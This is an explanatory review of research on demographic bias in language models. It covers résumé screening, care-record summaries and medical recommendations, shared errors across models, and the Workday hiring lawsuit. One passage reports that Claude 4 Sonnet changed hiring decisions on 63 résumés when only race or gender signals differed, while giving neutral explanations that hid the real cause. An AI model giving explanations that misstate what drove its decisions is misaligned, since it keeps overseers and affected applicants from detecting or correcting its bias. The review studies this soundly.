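On average, post-training made the models 1.1 to 1.5 points more likely to call back Black and female applicants, but a few models accounted for most of the change. Post-training seems to have removed a racial bias from two of the ten base models. Gemma 3's gap against Black applicants shrank from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Across the other eight models, the average shift on race was close to zero.

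Post-training mostly increased age bias. Post-trained models were 3.6 points less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Granite 4 had no age gap as a base model but a 10-point gap after post-training. An auditor who checked only race would have concluded that post-training had made it fairer. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that the age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, which also did the most to improve the model's choice of qualified applicants. A company that builds on such an assistant would inherit a bias that came mostly from the developer's post-training.

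### When company details bring the bias back

A model can pass a simple audit and still be biased in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés, with an instruction against discrimination in every prompt. With little other context, the race gap in four open-weight models was at most about 2 points. The researchers then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

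Adding details from Meta raised the gap in Mistral Small from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and gave neutral reasons each time. So a company can't detect this kind of bias by reading the model's explanations.

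The warnings against discrimination may have contributed to the gap, since they could lead a model to favour the group it predicts will be disadvantaged. The gap varied with the wording of the warning and reached 15 points in some combinations. Because every prompt contained a warning, the experiment can't separate the warning's effect from that of the company details.

Editing the models' activations worked better than warning them. Karvonen and Marks subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other to get a direction, much as Gupta and colleagues did for misleading cues. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

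new activations = old activations − (score − midpoint) × direction.

If résumés with White names score 4 on average and those with Black names score 0, the edit gives every résumé a score of 2, so the model can no longer use that signal. The edit kept the gap below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But a company needs access to the model's weights to make the edit.

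### Why the audits disagree

Studies disagree over which group models favour, partly because the models differ in age and partly because the audits differ in design. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. Switching from rating applicants to ranking them affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did. Another study Young and Matthews cite found that different ways of signalling the same group can lead to different conclusions about bias, even about which group is favoured. Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect is an example.

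A 2024 paper by Wilson and Caliskan, cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), examined gender and racial bias in how models retrieve résumés. A model that searches résumés for the best matches for a job may show a bias that doesn't appear when it answers yes or no about one applicant.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a version that had no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name signalled a Black, Hispanic or White applicant. An audit that compared only the three groups with one another could miss this difference.

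Models sometimes change their answers at random. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs of identical prompts. Random changes like these could account for many of the 1,396 pairs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two applicants differently. But they should favour each group about equally often, so they can't explain why 953 of those pairs favoured one group and 443 favoured the other.

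### Summaries of care records

A model can affect a decision without making it. English councils provide social care according to people's needs, and staff may read a summary of someone's records before deciding how urgently to act. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used real notes about 617 older people in London and made a gender-swapped version of each. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

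Of the two newer models, both from 2024, Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, while Gemma used more words about health for men than for women and described men's disabilities more directly.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
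| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of Gemma's summaries, a man went to hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same notes had "health complications". The man's illnesses were in the notes, and the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out for women. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis.

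The average difference is small. With about 3,700 summaries for each gender, men got roughly one extra physical health term in every five or six summaries. But an omission like the one above could matter a lot to the person. Rickman didn't test whether care workers made different decisions after reading the summaries.

A general measure of sentiment could have led to the wrong conclusion, because Gemma's summaries were more positive about women. A more positive summary might help a job applicant but could hurt someone who needs care. Wording also matters in hiring. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) finds that differences linked to names come mainly from the evaluative wording in AI-written résumé summaries, and that this wording makes later hiring decisions less stable.

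Rickman tested the models directly, not a product in use. Llama 3 also prepared the gender-swapped notes, which may have made them easier for it to summarise evenly, although a program checked that the sentences in each pair had the same number of words. The difference between the two models shows that bias in summaries isn't inevitable, but not which stage of training caused it.

### Medical recommendations

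The largest of these medical audits found that the models' advice changed with the patient's background. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients.

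*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The models also directed Black and homeless patients more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Procedures and psychiatric referrals can harm patients if they are unnecessary.

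Young and Matthews found no such differences by race or sex in the treatment of pain. In their larger study, 17 models answered questions about 50 cases written by clinicians and six that the researchers had drafted with an AI model. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and average pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker because a smaller study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

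Both sets of findings can be true, because Young and Matthews varied only race and sex and asked only about pain, while the Mount Sinai team also varied income, housing and sexual orientation and asked about a wider range of care. Consistent with this, another audit that Young and Matthews cite found that psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority in emergency triage, but race, language and insurance did not.

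The choice of model affected pain treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore greatly change its patients' treatment without treating any group worse than another.

### One applicant and several employers

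These audits examine one model at a time. If many employers build on the same model, they may all reject the same person. Suppose a heating engineer applies to five companies, each of which interviews a quarter of its applicants. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five reject the engineer is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If they all use the same software with the same settings, they make the same decision, and the chance is 75%. Each company still rejects 75% of its applicants, so an audit of any one of them would find no change.

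*Picking on the Same Person* calls this effect outcome homogenization and measures it as

*H* = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed people independently.

In the example, *H* is 0.75/0.24, or about 3.2. A value of 1 means no homogenization. If three of the companies used one vendor's software and two used another's, and the two programs decided independently, the chance of rejection by all five would be 0.75², or 56%, and *H* would be about 2.4. A high value doesn't always mean the decisions are unfair, because every company should reject an engineer who lacks the required licence.

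Human prejudice varies between employers. *Picking on the Same Person* cites a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by those firms could still apply to less biased ones, but would face the same bias everywhere if all firms used the same biased software.

### Whether shared parts cause shared failures

The paper also tests whether systems that share parts fail the same people. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained classifiers on American census data for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or has health insurance. The classifiers generally failed more of the same people when they all learned from the same people's records than when each learned from different people's records. Accuracy was almost the same either way. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so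 comparing group averages could miss much of it.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs. The adapted models shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch did, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

They also adapted RoBERTa to four text tasks in three ways. Training only a classifier on top of the unchanged model produced the most homogenization. Changing all the weights produced less, and so did changing only small offsets in each layer, which left 99.92% of the weights untouched. The share of weights that products have in common is therefore a poor predictor of how many failures they share. This is evidence against the simplest version of inheritance, though it comes from small models. The text experiments also could compare only men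 and women as groups, because no individual appeared in all four tasks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested many more models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard, compared with about 13% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

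The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the ratings with those given by humans. They then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature added to the agreement between two models' errors. For résumés, the figures are correlations.

| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard | Résumés |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two average models from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
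| Added by the same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Added by the same architecture | +0.076 | not tested | not tested |
| Added if both models are unusually accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The last row is for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On résumés, high accuracy added about four times as much agreement as a shared developer did, and the effect of a shared developer wasn't statistically significant. Models from different companies already showed most of the agreement. An employer that switches vendors to avoid its competitors' mistakes may therefore gain little.

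The résumé correlations may be too high because the researchers treated human ratings as the right answers. If a person misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error. The second-to-last row doesn't measure inheritance from a common base model, because two models can share an architecture (the design of the network) without sharing any trained weights.

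Some pairs of models agree so closely in their errors that a common origin seems likely. On questions that both got wrong, two Llama models, one of which was built on a text model related to the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that they are related. A business that buys from two vendors could use this kind of test to check whether their products give independent answers.

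### What shared errors could do to a job market

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that employers as a group can make worse decisions when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any single employer. Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on applicants by having 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with one of 20 language models, picked at random, about 20% got none.

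Applicants who do get offers may benefit. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, so shared rankings didn't reduce the number of jobs. When all the firms used the same model, the people hired got jobs they preferred, because several firms wanted the same applicants. But sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when the firms ranked applicants at random.

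Bone and colleagues studied which stage of training makes models agree. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that person back less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If every model had tossed a coin for each applicant, about 1% would have been excluded.

Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications. After post-training, the average correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.38 once differences between demographic groups were averaged out, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. However, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

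The experiment probably overstates how much post-training would increase exclusion in a real job market. The base models may have agreed less partly because they were worse at the task and answered more randomly. All ten models also compared each applicant with the same single rival, so an "excluded" applicant may simply have been the weaker of the two, whereas real employers compare an applicant with different people. Even so, developers' separate post-training made their models more alike, which suggests that a shared base model isn't the only source of shared decisions.

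### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in California over software that employers use to screen job applicants. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), he alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

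The rulings so far concern whether the claims can proceed and do not decide whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

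On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. It argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. If so, Workday's customers share less than the five heating companies in the example. The hearing on the age group is scheduled for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

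The case doesn't measure inherited bias. The 15,000 people chose to join, so their number can't be used to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants. Even a verdict against Workday might not identify the source of a bias, for the same reasons that a fabricated answer is hard to trace. To find it, an expert would have to compare how each feature and any model it was built from scored similarly qualified older and younger applicants.
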